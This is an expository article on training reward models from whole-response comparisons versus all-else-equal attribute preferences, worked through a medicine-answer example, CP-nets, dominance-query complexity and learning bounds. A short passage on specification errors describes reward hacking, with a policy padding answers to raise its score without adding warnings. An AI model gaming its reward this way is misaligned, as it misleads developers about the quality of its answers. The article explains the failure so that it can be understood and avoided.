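# All-Else-Equal Feedback and Whole-Response Comparisons in Reward Modeling

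## What annotators are asked when a reward model is trained

A reward model is trained on feedback to score responses. Developers use those scores to train another model, the policy, which is usually a language model that answers people's requests. Most of the feedback comes from annotators who read a request and two responses, then pick the better response. This is called a holistic comparison, because the annotator judges each response as a whole and gives no reason. Developers can instead ask about one attribute at a time, meaning any property of a response that an annotator can assess separately, such as correctness, length or tone. They may also tell the annotator to treat everything else as equal. Logicians have studied all-else-equal (*ceteris paribus*) preferences since the 1950s. Whether these preferences are a better basis for a reward than holistic comparisons is a newer question.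 It is also ambiguous, because researchers use "attribute-level feedback" to describe several quite different questions.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), into four steps. First, annotators rank a language model's outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, if several annotators have ranked the same outputs, developers combine their answers, perhaps by majority vote. Third, the developers fit a reward model to the rankings so that it can score outputs nobody has ranked. Fourth, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring outputs more often. Some methods, the best known being direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, but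 they still need the same answers from annotators.

Human annotators' answers are expensive. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert puts the price of a smaller data contract at about $500,000. Partly for that reason, many teams use a judge model, a language model that compares responses and gives preferences in place of a human annotator.

A comparison is a choice and a reward is a number, so developers need a rule that connects the two. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns each response a reward r and sets

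P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If response A has a reward of 2 and response B a reward of 1, the difference is 1. Sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that annotators will choose A about 73% of the time. It would predict 50% if the rewards were equal and about 95% if A's reward were higher by 3.

Training reverses this calculation, starting with the annotator's choice and finding rewards that make it likely. For each comparison, the reward model incurs a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotator's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average penalty over the dataset. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward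 differences. Because the formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, adding 10 to both leaves the probability at 73%, and a score is meaningful only relative to the score of another response to the same request.

### What one choice leaves out

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how language models should use what they remember about a person, participants saw a query with two responses side by side. They rated which response they would rather receive on a five-point scale, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". They were told to give their overall preference, and the instructions did not present more personalization as good in itself. Participants could add a note explaining their choice.

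Even the strength of the preference often goes unused. An early Anthropic project collected answers on an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so rules out ties. Lambert reports that the researchers, like others since, reduced each answer to a binary label before training the reward model, keeping only which response won. That label is also only relative, since both responses may be wrong and the annotator may have picked the less wrong one.

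An example makes the loss concrete. A user asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take two particular medicines together. Three yes/no attributes describe each possible answer:

- **W**: the answer gives a safety warning.
- **D**: the answer gives dosage detail.
- **L**: the answer is short.

The sign ¬ marks an attribute that an answer lacks, so WD¬L is a long answer with a warning and dosage detail. Real answers vary in many more ways, but three attributes alone allow eight kinds of answer and 28 pairs of different kinds. The two answers differ in only one attribute in 12 of those pairs, and in two or three attributes in the other 16.

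Suppose an annotator compares WD¬L, a long answer with a warning and dosage detail, with ¬W¬DL, a short answer with neither, and chooses the long one. The reason may be the warning, the dosage detail, a preference for long answers, or some mixture. Suppose also that one candidate reward model adds a point for a warning and ignores everything else, while another subtracts a point from any short answer. Both models score the chosen answer one point higher, predict the annotator's choice with probability 0.73, and incur the same penalty. But their predictions differ if the next pair sets a short answer with a warning against a long answer without one, and neither gives dosage detail. The first model then gives the short answer a 0.73 probability of being chosen, and the second gives that probability to the long answer.

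More comparisons would distinguish the two models if the dataset contained enough pairs in which warnings and length vary independently. Otherwise, the data do not determine the reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the example of a dataset in which every rejected response is obviously bad. A reward model trained on it may learn coarse preferences about format or refusals but nothing about subtle truthfulness. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists the factors combined in the single score, including honesty, tone, format, length, the annotator's culture and the screen layout.

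*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) tries to recover the missing reasons afterwards. It prompts a language model to infer, from the request, the chosen response and the rejected one, which features probably led the annotator to the choice. The model picks one feature out of five in each of five areas: style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness. This adds reasons to the dataset, but they are the model's guesses at the annotator's reasons, and the comparison alone contains nothing to check them against.

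When a comparison doesn't record why the annotator preferred a response, the reward model may learn to reward length when the developers want it to reward warnings. This is a specification error, a mismatch between what the reward measures and what the developers want. Such errors include missing criteria and wrong weights. Annotators can also introduce them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a labeler who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong.

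Training a policy against a faulty reward can then lead to reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while the quality it was meant to measure stagnates or falls. In the medicine example, the policy pads its answers with general remarks, which raises its scores without making its warnings more frequent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) attributes such behavior to a reward function that does not properly reflect the task. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) adds the strength of the optimizer as a cause. A reward model that confuses length with warnings may predict annotators' choices quite well on ordinary pairs, where longer answers tend to contain more warnings, but training against it does not reward the policy for preserving that correlation.

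### Round tables and square tables

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson introduces the all-else-equal preference in *Pairwise Combinative Preferences* (2001) with a remark he made to his wife when they were choosing a living room table: "A round table is better than a square one." He meant that, for their living room, a round table was better than a square one if the two were otherwise much alike, with about the same height and price and a similar wood and finish, not that every round table was better than every square one. Hansson's *What is ceteris paribus preference?* (1996) opens with the same example.

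An all-else-equal preference is a preference for one value of an attribute over another when every other attribute is held fixed. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011) quote the table example in *CP-nets* and stress how weak such statements are. We can't tell from Hansson's remark whether he would choose an expensive round table over a cheap square one.

The same goes for an annotator who remarks that short answers about medicines are better than long ones. Read in Hansson's way, the remark means that a short answer is better than a long one that matches it on warning and dosage detail. It covers four of the 28 pairs, one for each combination of W and D, and leaves the other 24 unranked. The annotator may also add a condition, either a context or a value of another attribute, under which the preference holds. "If the answer gives a warning, I prefer it short" covers only two pairs, WDL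 over WD¬L and W¬DL over W¬D¬L. Conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, are a notation for collections of such statements.

People also differ in what they count as "else". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) describes a man who prefers red wine to white, all else equal, but not when only the red wine is poisonous. This exception is consistent with his preference because the wines differ in more than color. The entry also notes that the phrase can mean "all else being normal", which allows for exceptions even when all else is equal. For example, a short and a long answer to a user who has already taken an overdose can be equal in every other respect and still fall outside what the annotator had in mind when praising short answers. A stated condition can exclude such a case only if someone has thought of it.

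### Five questions that sound alike

In an experiment on feedback about attributes, researchers might ask annotators any of the following questions, alone or alongside the holistic question for comparison.

| Question | Wording in the medicine example | All-else-equal preference? |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic comparison | Which of these two answers is better? | No |
| Attribute judgment | How much dosage detail does this answer give? Which of the two gives more? | No |
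| Preference about one attribute of an existing pair | Which answer's length do you prefer? | No |
| Comparison within a single-attribute pair | These two answers differ only in the warning. Which is better? | Yes, for these two answers |
| General preference under a condition | If an answer gives a warning, do you prefer it short or long, other things being equal? | Yes, for every pair that meets the condition |

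Most experiments described as attribute-level feedback use attribute judgments or preferences about one attribute of an existing pair of responses. Their results are still useful, but they are only indirect evidence about all-else-equal preferences. For example, two annotators can agree about which answer gives more dosage detail but disagree about whether the detail is an improvement.

An attribute judgment describes a response without implying that more of the attribute is better. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), a study of machine-written answers on discussion platforms, used separate questions for attribute and preference. Its 100 annotators saw a machine-written answer beside a real user's answer, without knowing which was which. They said which answer looked more like the work of a real user and which one they would prefer to like or endorse. Both questions appeared on the same page,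 with an instruction to treat them as separate judgments. Only the endorsement question asks for a preference, and it is a holistic comparison.

Coyne observes that some wordings, such as "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?", ask the annotator for evidence about a fact, while a bare request for a preference can leave the decision to the annotator. If an annotator misreads a dosage, a pharmacist can correct the error, but a liking for short answers is not that kind of error. Coyne mainly recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing the annotators, the wording and the method of combining answers for each. Someone still has to decide how much each dimension counts, which in a rubric (a weighted list of tests that a response passes or fails) means choosing the weights.

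The question "Which answer's length do you prefer?" comes closer because it asks for a preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) calls a preference with respect to a single aspect a partial preference, as when someone ranks building designs by sustainability alone or by looks alone, and contrasts it with a total preference, "all things considered". But the other attributes in an existing pair usually differ, and the annotator has to make an effort to disregard them. With WD¬L and ¬W¬DL, for example, one annotator sets the content aside and prefers the short answer's length. Another prefers the long answer's length because its extra sentences contain the warning. Both have answered the question sensibly, but nobody can tell from the recorded labels that they understood it differently.

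A pair of responses that differ in only one attribute removes the need for that effort. Annotators can be asked the same question as in a holistic comparison, "Which is better?", because the answer can only be about that one difference. But using such a pair doesn't guarantee that the answer is a preference. *PrefPalette* (2025) used a large language model to rewrite texts so that the versions differed only in a target attribute, then trained small models on the pairs to recognize how strongly a text shows that attribute. The pairs would suit an all-else-equal preference question, but the small models learned from them to judge the attribute, not which text is better.

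Annotators can state a general preference without seeing any responses. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* contrasts wanting one's living room painted pink rather than grey, which is a choice between fixed alternatives, with preferring pink to grey, which concerns a property that indefinitely many things could have. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) gives designers of recommender systems a practical reason to ask about properties, because comparing two cars with dozens of attributes each is burdensome and users cannot compare two films they have not seen. The paper proposes asking "truck or coupe?" and interpreting the answer as all else equal, meaning that the preference should hold for any values of the remaining attributes, as long as both vehicles share them.

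That reads a lot into a two-word answer. The annotator has no text to react to and may not think of the exceptions. The question also needs more careful wording than one about a concrete pair of responses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that preferring a dog to a cat can mean wanting a dog and no cat rather than a cat and no dog. For someone who already has a cat, it can mean preferring to have both animals over having the cat alone. "I prefer a warning to dosage detail" is ambiguous in the same way. It also compares two attributes, whereas an all-else-equal preference compares two values of the same attribute. A reward model can use the answer only if the question names the attribute, the two values and the condition.

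## What all-else-equal statements mean: conditional preference networks

In the medicine example, a single all-else-equal statement ranks only a few pairs of answers. Several statements together can rank pairs that none of them ranks alone, but they can also leave pairs unranked or contradict one another. Logicians and computer scientists have worked out when each of these happens.

### From a logic of "better" to a network

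According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Halldén's *On the Logic of "Better"* (1957) is often considered the start of preference logic. Halldén added symbols for "better" and "equally good" to ordinary logic, with rules such as transitivity: if p is better than q and q is better than r, then p is better than r. In *The Logic of Preference* (1963), von Wright included a rule called amplification, which holds everything else constant. Someone who prefers p to q must still prefer p whether some further fact r is true on both sides or false on both sides. An annotator who prefers answers with a warning must therefore prefer them among short answers and among long ones. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues, 2020) credits von Wright with introducing the all-else-equal preference.

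Doyle and Wellman (1994), in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, show why preference statements need "all else equal." Without it, "high-paying jobs are better than low-paying ones" might mean that every high-paying job is at least as good as every low-paying one. Suppose someone also says, in the same sense, that jobs with short hours are better than jobs with long hours. Then a high-paying job with long hours is at least as good as a low-paying job with short hours, because of the pay. The reverse is also true, because of the hours. The two jobs must then be equally good, so the speaker cannot state a preference between them.

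Doyle and Wellman avoid this by comparing two outcomes only if they are equivalent in other respects, where context determines what counts as equivalent. They object that von Wright did not address the difficulty of specifying "all else".

CP-nets, which Boutilier and colleagues introduced in 1999, made such preferences practical to store and compute with. A person can rank eight kinds of answer by hand, but ten yes/no attributes allow 1,024. A CP-net avoids listing them all because a person's preference about one attribute often depends on only a few others.

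### Parents and preference tables

An attribute X is preferentially independent of the others if the preference between its values stays the same whatever values the others take. Write x₁ and x₂ for any two values of X, y₁ and y₂ for any two combinations of values of all the other attributes, and ≽ for "at least as good as". The condition is

x₁y₁ ≽ x₂y₁ exactly when x₁y₂ ≽ x₂y₂.

Conditional preferential independence is the same property once some attributes Z have fixed values z:

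x₁y₁z ≽ x₂y₁z exactly when x₁y₂z ≽ x₂y₂z.

Here y₁ and y₂ range over values of the remaining attributes. If the property holds for every z, then X is conditionally independent of those attributes given Z.

To build a CP-net, the annotator names the parents of each attribute, which are the other attributes that can change the preferences over its values. The annotator then ranks the attribute's values for every combination of its parents' values. The result is a graph with an arrow from each parent to each of its children, and a preference table at each attribute.

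Suppose an annotator makes the following four all-else-equal statements about the medicine answers. The symbol > means "is preferred to", and L still means the answer is short.

| Attribute | Parent | Condition | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | None | Always | W > ¬W |
| Dosage detail | Warning | If W | D > ¬D |
| Dosage detail | Warning | If ¬W | ¬D > D |
| Length | None | Always | L > ¬L |

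The third row makes sense if the annotator fears that dosage figures without a warning will encourage the user to take both medicines. The network has a single arrow, from W to D, because the dependence runs one way. The annotator wants dosage detail only if there is a warning, but wants a warning whether or not the answer gives dosage detail.

*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) points out that arrows in graphs of this family represent the structure of preferences, whereas arrows in a causal graph represent causes. Warnings and dosage detail might appear together in nearly every answer in a dataset without either being a parent of the other, and an annotator's preferences could link two attributes that are statistically unrelated.

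Tables are compact only when attributes have few parents, because an attribute with k yes/no parents needs 2ᵏ rows. Fargier and Mengin (2021), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages*, give an example in which someone wants a feature only if n separate conditions all hold. A plain list needs n + 1 statements about that feature, one for the case where all the conditions hold and one for each condition that might fail. The CP-net's table needs 2ⁿ rows. With ten conditions, the list has 11 statements and the table has 1,024 rows.

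A ranking of all the answers from best to worst satisfies a CP-net if it agrees with every row of every table. For the row L > ¬L, it must place WDL above WD¬L, W¬DL above W¬D¬L, and so on for all four pairs that differ only in length. A CP-net entails that one answer is better than another if every ranking that satisfies it puts the first above the second.

### The eight answers in order

The warnings row and the length row each rank four single-attribute pairs, and the two dosage-detail rows rank two each, so together they rank all 12.

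Transitivity implies further comparisons. Among short answers, WDL beats W¬DL because of the dosage detail, and W¬DL beats ¬W¬DL because of the warning, so WDL beats ¬W¬DL. No single statement covers the last two answers, which differ in two attributes. Boutilier and colleagues call a change in one attribute that makes an answer better an improving flip. They prove that in a network without cycles, one answer is better than another in every satisfying ranking exactly when a chain of improving flips leads from the worse answer to the better one.

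The following grid shows the complete order. An answer beats every answer that is below it in its column, to its right in its row, or both below it and to its right.

| Content, from best to worst | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Warning and dosage detail | WDL | WD¬L |
| Warning only | W¬DL | W¬D¬L |
| Neither | ¬W¬DL | ¬W¬D¬L |
| Dosage detail only | ¬WDL | ¬WD¬L |

The two columns contain six pairs each, and all 12 are settled. Another four pairs lie within a row, and the short answer wins each one. The answers in the remaining 12 pairs differ in both row and column. In six of these pairs, the answer with better content is also shorter, so it wins. In total, 22 of the 28 pairs are settled: 12 directly from the tables and ten through a chain.

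In the other six pairs, the answer with better content is the longer one:

- WD¬L against W¬DL
- WD¬L against ¬W¬DL
- WD¬L against ¬WDL
- W¬D¬L against ¬W¬DL
- W¬D¬L against ¬WDL
- ¬W¬D¬L against ¬WDL

Two extreme rankings show that the four statements leave these pairs open. One annotator puts content first and uses length only to break ties, reading the grid row by row. Another puts every short answer above every long one, reading down the left column and then the right. Both rankings satisfy all four statements, and they agree on 22 pairs and disagree only on these six. The second annotator ranks ¬WDL, a short answer with dosage figures and no warning, above WD¬L, a long answer with both. The four statements allow this, though most people would find it alarming.

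The second pair on the list is the holistic comparison that began the medicine example. The annotator's choice there cannot be predicted from the four statements. However, the statements do imply that a short answer with a warning is better than a long answer without one if neither gives dosage detail, which determines the preference in the pair that separated the two candidate reward models.

Some chains pass through answers that nobody has written. WDL beats ¬W¬DL only through W¬DL, so the conclusion depends on the annotator's preferences about short answers with a warning and no dosage detail, even if the dataset contains no such answers. Doyle and Wellman illustrate the problem with a population of five types of people, in which everyone short is fat and everyone fat is short. Someone who prefers taller people to shorter ones and thinner people to fatter ones, all else equal, has still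 not ranked the short, fat type against anyone, because that type differs from every other in both height and weight. Comparing them requires intermediate cases, real or fictitious.

The conditional statement about dosage detail also helps rank imperfect answers. Calegari and colleagues use the same structure for the rules of an imaginary town that forbids dogs, requires a fence where there is a dog, and forbids fences otherwise. A CP-net can rank a house with a fenced dog above one with an unfenced dog, and a house with neither dog nor fence above both. A theory that only separates ideal situations from non-ideal ones cannot express the rule about fencing dogs, since an ideal town has no dogs. Similarly, the annotator's best answer contains a warning, but the table still gives a preference about dosage detail for answers without a warning.

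### Finding the best answer

A CP-net can have a single best answer despite the open pairs. A procedure called the forward sweep finds it by going through the attributes, parents before children, and giving each one its preferred value. In the medicine example, the sweep selects a warning, then dosage detail because there is a warning, and then a short answer, which gives WDL.

To prove that this works, we can start from any answer and make the same choices one at a time. Each choice either improves the answer or leaves it unchanged, since the attribute's parents already have their final values and every other attribute stays fixed for that step. Every starting point leads to the same final answer, so that answer beats all the others. The procedure visits each attribute once.

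The sweep also works when some values are fixed in advance. If the website displays its own warning and the answer must omit it, the sweep keeps ¬W, selects ¬D because the answer has no warning, and selects L, so the best permitted answer is ¬W¬DL. The annotator's preference about dosage detail might change when the warning appears elsewhere on the page, but representing that would require a new attribute.

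Boutilier and colleagues describe a system that used this procedure to display medical records. In their example, a physician states preferences about how to present six items, including X-ray images, a CT scan and written notes. When a reader chooses how to view one item, the system keeps that choice fixed and finds the best presentation of the others.

A network without cycles is also always consistent, meaning that at least one ranking satisfies it. Boutilier and colleagues prove this by building one. They start with an attribute that has no parents, which every acyclic network must have, and rank every answer with its preferred value above every answer without it. They then remove the attribute, keep the table rows that apply in each group, and repeat the procedure within the groups. In the medicine example, taking W first, then D and L, produces the ranking that puts content first, while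 starting with L produces the one that puts length first. How the method ranks the open pairs therefore depends on the order in which it takes the attributes.

### Priorities that nobody stated

In the grid, W¬DL, a short answer with a warning but no dosage detail, ranks above ¬W¬DL, a short answer with neither. The first answer violates the annotator's preference about dosage detail, because answers with a warning should have it. The second satisfies that preference and violates only the one about warnings. Violating the parent's preference is therefore worse than violating the child's, even though the annotator never said whether a warning matters more than dosage detail.

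This follows from holding D fixed while W changes. Adding a warning to ¬W¬DL gives W¬DL, which is an improvement according to the first row of the table. But adding the warning also makes it wrong to leave out dosage detail, which was right before. By preferring warnings *all else equal*, the annotator has accepted this drawback. Boutilier and colleagues call the resulting priority somewhat surprising.

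It may surprise the annotator too. Someone who says "warnings are better" may be picturing a good answer with a warning and a good answer without one, each with the appropriate amount of dosage detail. Those answers are WD and ¬W¬D, which differ in both attributes. The all-else-equal comparisons are WD against ¬WD, and W¬D against ¬W¬D. A developer who wants to store the reply in a CP-net should show the annotator both pairs.

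The priority has limits. Boutilier and colleagues describe a diner who prefers meat to fish as a main course. The diner wants fish soup before meat and vegetable soup before fish, and white wine with fish soup but red with vegetable soup. The main course is the parent of the soup, and the soup is the parent of the wine. Compare two dinners:

- meat, vegetable soup and white wine, which violates the preferences about soup and wine
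- fish, vegetable soup and red wine, which violates only the preference about the main course

The network leaves this pair open, so a single violation higher up does not necessarily outweigh two violations lower down.

It is the only open pair among the diner's eight possible dinners. The medicine network, with one arrow instead of two, leaves six pairs open. If the annotator had wanted dosage detail regardless of the warning, the network would have had no arrows and nine open pairs. In these three examples, each extra dependence settles more pairs because it adds a priority. Some of the additional information therefore comes from how the questions are structured, and an annotator who carelessly named a parent would have settled those extra pairs by accident.

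### Contradictions from reasonable answers

The guarantee of consistency disappears if two attributes are each other's parents. Suppose an annotator gives these four replies:

- If there is a warning, include dosage detail, so that the user knows how much is safe.
- If there is no warning, leave out dosage detail, since the figures might encourage the user.
- If there is dosage detail, leave out the warning, because the limits already convey the danger.
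- If there is no dosage detail, include the warning.

Each reply is defensible, but together they give

WD > W¬D > ¬W¬D > ¬WD > WD,

so the first answer is better than itself. No ranking can satisfy these replies. Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2008), in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, give the same pattern in abstract form. A developer who checked each reply for plausibility, or looked only for two replies that directly contradict each other, would not find the problem.

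Not every cycle causes a contradiction. Goldsmith and colleagues also describe a diner who prefers red wine with meat and white wine with fish, and who prefers meat with red wine and fish with white wine. Each choice depends on the other, but both matching meals are preferred to the mismatched ones, and neither matching meal is preferred to the other. The forward sweep cannot start here, because both attributes have a parent, and there is no single best meal.

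Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Boutilier and colleagues consider only acyclic networks for most of their paper. They report difficulty thinking of sensible cyclic preferences in several domains, since a cycle implies that all the attributes in it are equally important. They also suggest merging the attributes in a cycle. For example, "warning and dosage detail" could become one attribute with four values, which the annotator would rank directly, although larger clusters soon require long tables. Goldsmith and colleagues argue in reply that acyclic networks cannot capture some ordinary preferences, such as the diner's. They add that, with yes/no attributes, any acyclic network is compatible with exponentially fewer complete rankings than are possible.

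Merging only fixes a badly chosen structure. It would accommodate the consistent diner, but the annotator who gave contradictory replies would have to change at least one of them.

Indifference can cause a contradiction even without a cycle. Suppose the annotator keeps the two conditional preferences about dosage detail but says, "I don't mind whether there's a warning." With ~ for "equally good", the replies imply

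WD > W¬D ~ ¬W¬D > ¬WD ~ WD.

Again, the first answer is better than itself. Perhaps the annotator wants the warning and the dosage detail to appear together or not at all, and doesn't mind which. That preference is sensible, but it isn't indifference about warnings with everything else fixed, because the annotator wants the warning only if the answer has dosage detail. A person can easily say "I don't mind" while imagining that the rest of the answer will be adjusted to match.

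Boutilier and colleagues give a condition that makes indifference safe in an otherwise acyclic network. If someone is indifferent between two values of a parent, the preferences about its children must be the same for both. The condition is worth checking because Laing, Thwaites and Gosling expect statements of indifference to be common in real applications (*Rank Pruning for Dominance Queries in CP-Nets*, 2017).

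A missing reply differs from a statement of indifference. In the imaginary town of Calegari and colleagues, the rules expressly allow people to keep a cat or not, which the paper treats as indifference. The rules do not mention bobcats, so having one and not having one are incomparable. Laing and colleagues suggest that their methods could also handle incomplete networks if one is willing to treat unknown preferences as indifference. In the medicine example, treating a missing reply about length this way would be harmless because length has no children. Doing the same for warnings would produce the contradiction above, although the annotator never expressed indifference about anything.

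### The cost of comparing two answers

*The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (2018) notes that a program can find the better answer in a single-attribute pair by reading one row of a table, which makes such pairs convenient questions for learning someone's network. For any other pair, the program must check whether a chain of improving flips connects the two answers. Computer scientists call this a dominance query.

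The search can be harder than it looks because a chain may need to change attributes on which the two options agree. Take the diner with three preferences again, and compare fish, fish soup and white wine with meat, fish soup and red wine. The second dinner is better, but the chain of improvements from the first has to change the soup and change it back:

1. Replace the fish soup with vegetable soup, which goes better with the fish.
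2. Replace the white wine with red, which goes better with vegetable soup.
3. Replace the fish with meat.
4. Replace the vegetable soup with fish soup, which goes better with the meat.

Boutilier and colleagues prove that these detours can make the shortest chain grow with the square of the number of attributes, even when the attributes form a simple line of parents and children. With no limit on the number of parents, the chain can grow exponentially.

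The cost of a dominance query therefore depends on the shape of the network. The table gives the main results for two-valued attributes.

| Shape of the network | Cost of a dominance query |
|---|---|
| No cycles, at most one parent per attribute | Proportional to the number of attributes |
| No loops even if the direction of the arrows is ignored, and a fixed limit on parents | Polynomial |
| At most one directed path between any two attributes | NP-complete |
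| Any acyclic network | At least as hard as the previous row |
| Any network, including those with cycles | PSPACE-complete |

The result in the first row, which covers the medicine network, comes from *Probabilistic Conditional Preference Networks* (2013). It improves on an earlier method by Boutilier and colleagues, whose running time grows with the square of the number of attributes. A "polynomial" running time, as in the next row, can still be long. If attributes have up to two parents, Boutilier and colleagues' bound grows with the seventh power of the number of attributes.

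A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (2018) shows that dominance queries remain hard even if no attribute has more than three parents. It also lists as an open problem whether these queries are even harder for some acyclic networks.

Goldsmith and colleagues proved that dominance queries are PSPACE-complete when networks may contain cycles. This makes them as hard as any problem that can be solved with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. Researchers expect the time needed for such problems to grow exponentially in the worst case. In a planning problem, a program looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. The proof translates planning problems into CP-nets where improving flips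 represent the actions. Dominance queries remain PSPACE-complete even if the network is known to be consistent. Checking for consistency is also PSPACE-complete, so there is no generally fast way to detect contradictions like the one about warnings and dosage detail.

These results describe what happens as networks grow, and they matter little when there are only a few attributes. The medicine example fits in a small grid. Ten yes/no attributes give 1,024 answers and 5,120 pairs of answers that differ in one attribute, and an ordinary computer can follow every chain or look for contradictions almost instantly. Thirty attributes give more than a billion answers, and exhaustive search is no longer a good option.

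Good search methods help between these extremes. Laing and colleagues generated 100 random acyclic networks for each size from three to ten yes/no attributes and ran ten random dominance queries on each network. They compared three ways of abandoning unpromising chains early, alone and in combination. The best single method was their own, which gives every outcome a numerical rank and drops a chain once the ranks show it cannot reach its target. Adding a rule that stops changing an attribute once it and all later ones match the target reduced the search further.

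A developer who needs only some ranking compatible with the annotator's statements can avoid dominance queries. Boutilier and colleagues show how to produce one for m answers with n attributes in time proportional to nm², provided the network is acyclic. But the ranking that puts length first in the medicine example is also compatible. A reward model trained on such a ranking would learn the procedure's ordering of the pairs the statements leave open as if it were the annotator's.

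With ten attributes, the unranked pairs are a much bigger problem than the computation. If no attribute depends on another, all-else-equal statements about every attribute settle 19 of the 28 pairs (68%) with three attributes, but only 58,025 of 523,776 (about 11%) with ten. In the remaining pairs, each answer is better on at least one attribute. More all-else-equal statements cannot help, because the annotator has already ranked every pair that differs on only one attribute. Fargier and Mengin point out that statements about one attribute at a time cannot express a bare trade-off, such as preferring a long answer with a warning to a short one without. Extensions such as TCP-nets, which add statements of relative importance, and UCP-nets, which add numbers, supply this missing information.

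## How many questions it takes to learn a person's preferences

All-else-equal statements leave many trade-offs open, but a few answers can settle a person's preferences for thousands of pairs that differ in only one attribute. The number of answers needed depends on what the developers already know about which attributes affect preferences about which others.

### Counting pairs and table rows

Take ten yes/no attributes, and suppose that preferences about each one depend on at most two others.

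| What is counted | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of answer | 2¹⁰ | 1,024 |
| Pairs of different kinds | 1,024 × 1,023 / 2 | 523,776 |
| Single-attribute pairs | 10 × 2⁹ | 5,120 |
| Rows in the preference tables | 10 × 2² | at most 40 |

Forty rows is slightly too many for a network without cycles, because at least one attribute must have no parents and another can have at most one. The largest possible network therefore has 1 + 2 + (8 × 4) = 35 rows. *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles, 2018) gives the general formula for the maximum number of rows with n yes/no attributes and at most k parents each: (n − k)2ᵏ + 2ᵏ − 1.

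If an attribute has two parents, each row of its table settles 128 single-attribute pairs, because the other seven attributes can take 2⁷ combinations of values. A developer who already knew every attribute's parents could settle all 5,120 single-attribute pairs with 35 answers. The number is this small because each attribute is assumed to depend on few others. Without a limit on parents, the tables can have 1,023 rows in total.

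The 35 rows require fewer answers than the 523,776 pairs partly because the tables don't record how the person would make trade-offs. Treating the whole difference as a gain in efficiency would therefore be misleading.

### Two measures of difficulty

Learning theorists have two standard ways to measure how much information a learner needs. The first is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of questions whose answers can come out in every possible combination, so that no answer can be predicted from the others.

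Suppose a developer assumes that the three attributes in the medicine example don't affect preferences about one another. One question about each attribute gives eight possible combinations of answers, and each combination fits some network. Adding a second question about warnings makes some combinations impossible, because the annotator can't want warnings in short answers and reject them in long ones. The VC dimension is therefore 3.

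Alanazi and colleagues prove that the VC dimension of acyclic networks over n attributes is 2ⁿ − 1 with no limit on parents. With at most k parents, it is at least (n − k)2ᵏ + 2ᵏ − 1. For ten attributes, the VC dimension is 1,023 without a limit and at least 35 with a limit of two parents. The lower bound equals the number of rows in the largest network because each row can be filled in either way, whatever the others contain.

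The VC dimension cannot exceed 1,023 because any set of 1,024 questions has at least one combination of choices that no consistent network can produce. The proof treats each of the 1,024 kinds of answer as a point and each question about a single-attribute pair as a line between two points. Any 1,024 lines between these points must form at least one closed loop. If the annotator's choices all pointed the same way around the loop, some kind of answer would be better than itself, which no consistent network allows.

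The VC dimension is most useful when the examples are chosen at random. The number of examples needed to reach a given accuracy and confidence then grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension.

The second measure, the teaching dimension, assumes a helper who already knows the annotator's network and chooses the smallest set of examples whose answers rule out every other network. The teaching dimension is the size of that set for the network that is hardest to teach. A learner without a helper may need more questions, but no method can guarantee success with fewer.

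Simple preferences are the hardest to teach. To show that a preference for short answers depends on nothing else, the helper has to rule out every possible exception. If an attribute can have any number of parents, any unasked pair could be an exception, so the teaching dimension for ten attributes is 5,120, the number of all pairs that differ in only one attribute.

A worked example by Alanazi and colleagues has the same structure as the medicine network. Its tables have only four rows, yet the helper needs ten of the 12 single-attribute pairs. The other two would test whether preferences about warnings depend on dosage detail, which is impossible because preferences about dosage detail already depend on the warning and the network has no cycles. If the developer knows that each attribute has at most one parent, six pairs are enough.

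### Finding out which attributes matter to which

In practice there is no helper, so the developer has to find the parents by asking questions. For networks with at most one parent per attribute, Alanazi and colleagues start by asking two questions about each attribute. Every other attribute changes value between the two questions, so if the attribute in question has a parent, the annotator's preference will change.

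In the medicine example, the annotator wants a warning both in a short answer with dosage detail and in a long answer without it, so the preference about warnings has no parent. Two similar questions show that the preference about length has no parent either. The annotator wants dosage detail in a short answer with a warning but not in a long answer without one, so the parent of the preference about dosage detail must be either the warning or the length. The seventh question is about dosage detail in a long answer with a warning. The annotator wants it there, so the parent is the warning.

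With more attributes, the algorithm finds the parent by changing half of the remaining candidates at a time and checking whether the preference changes. Each answer halves the number of candidates. For ten attributes, the first stage takes 20 questions. At most nine attributes can have a parent, and each search takes at most four questions, so the total is at most 56.

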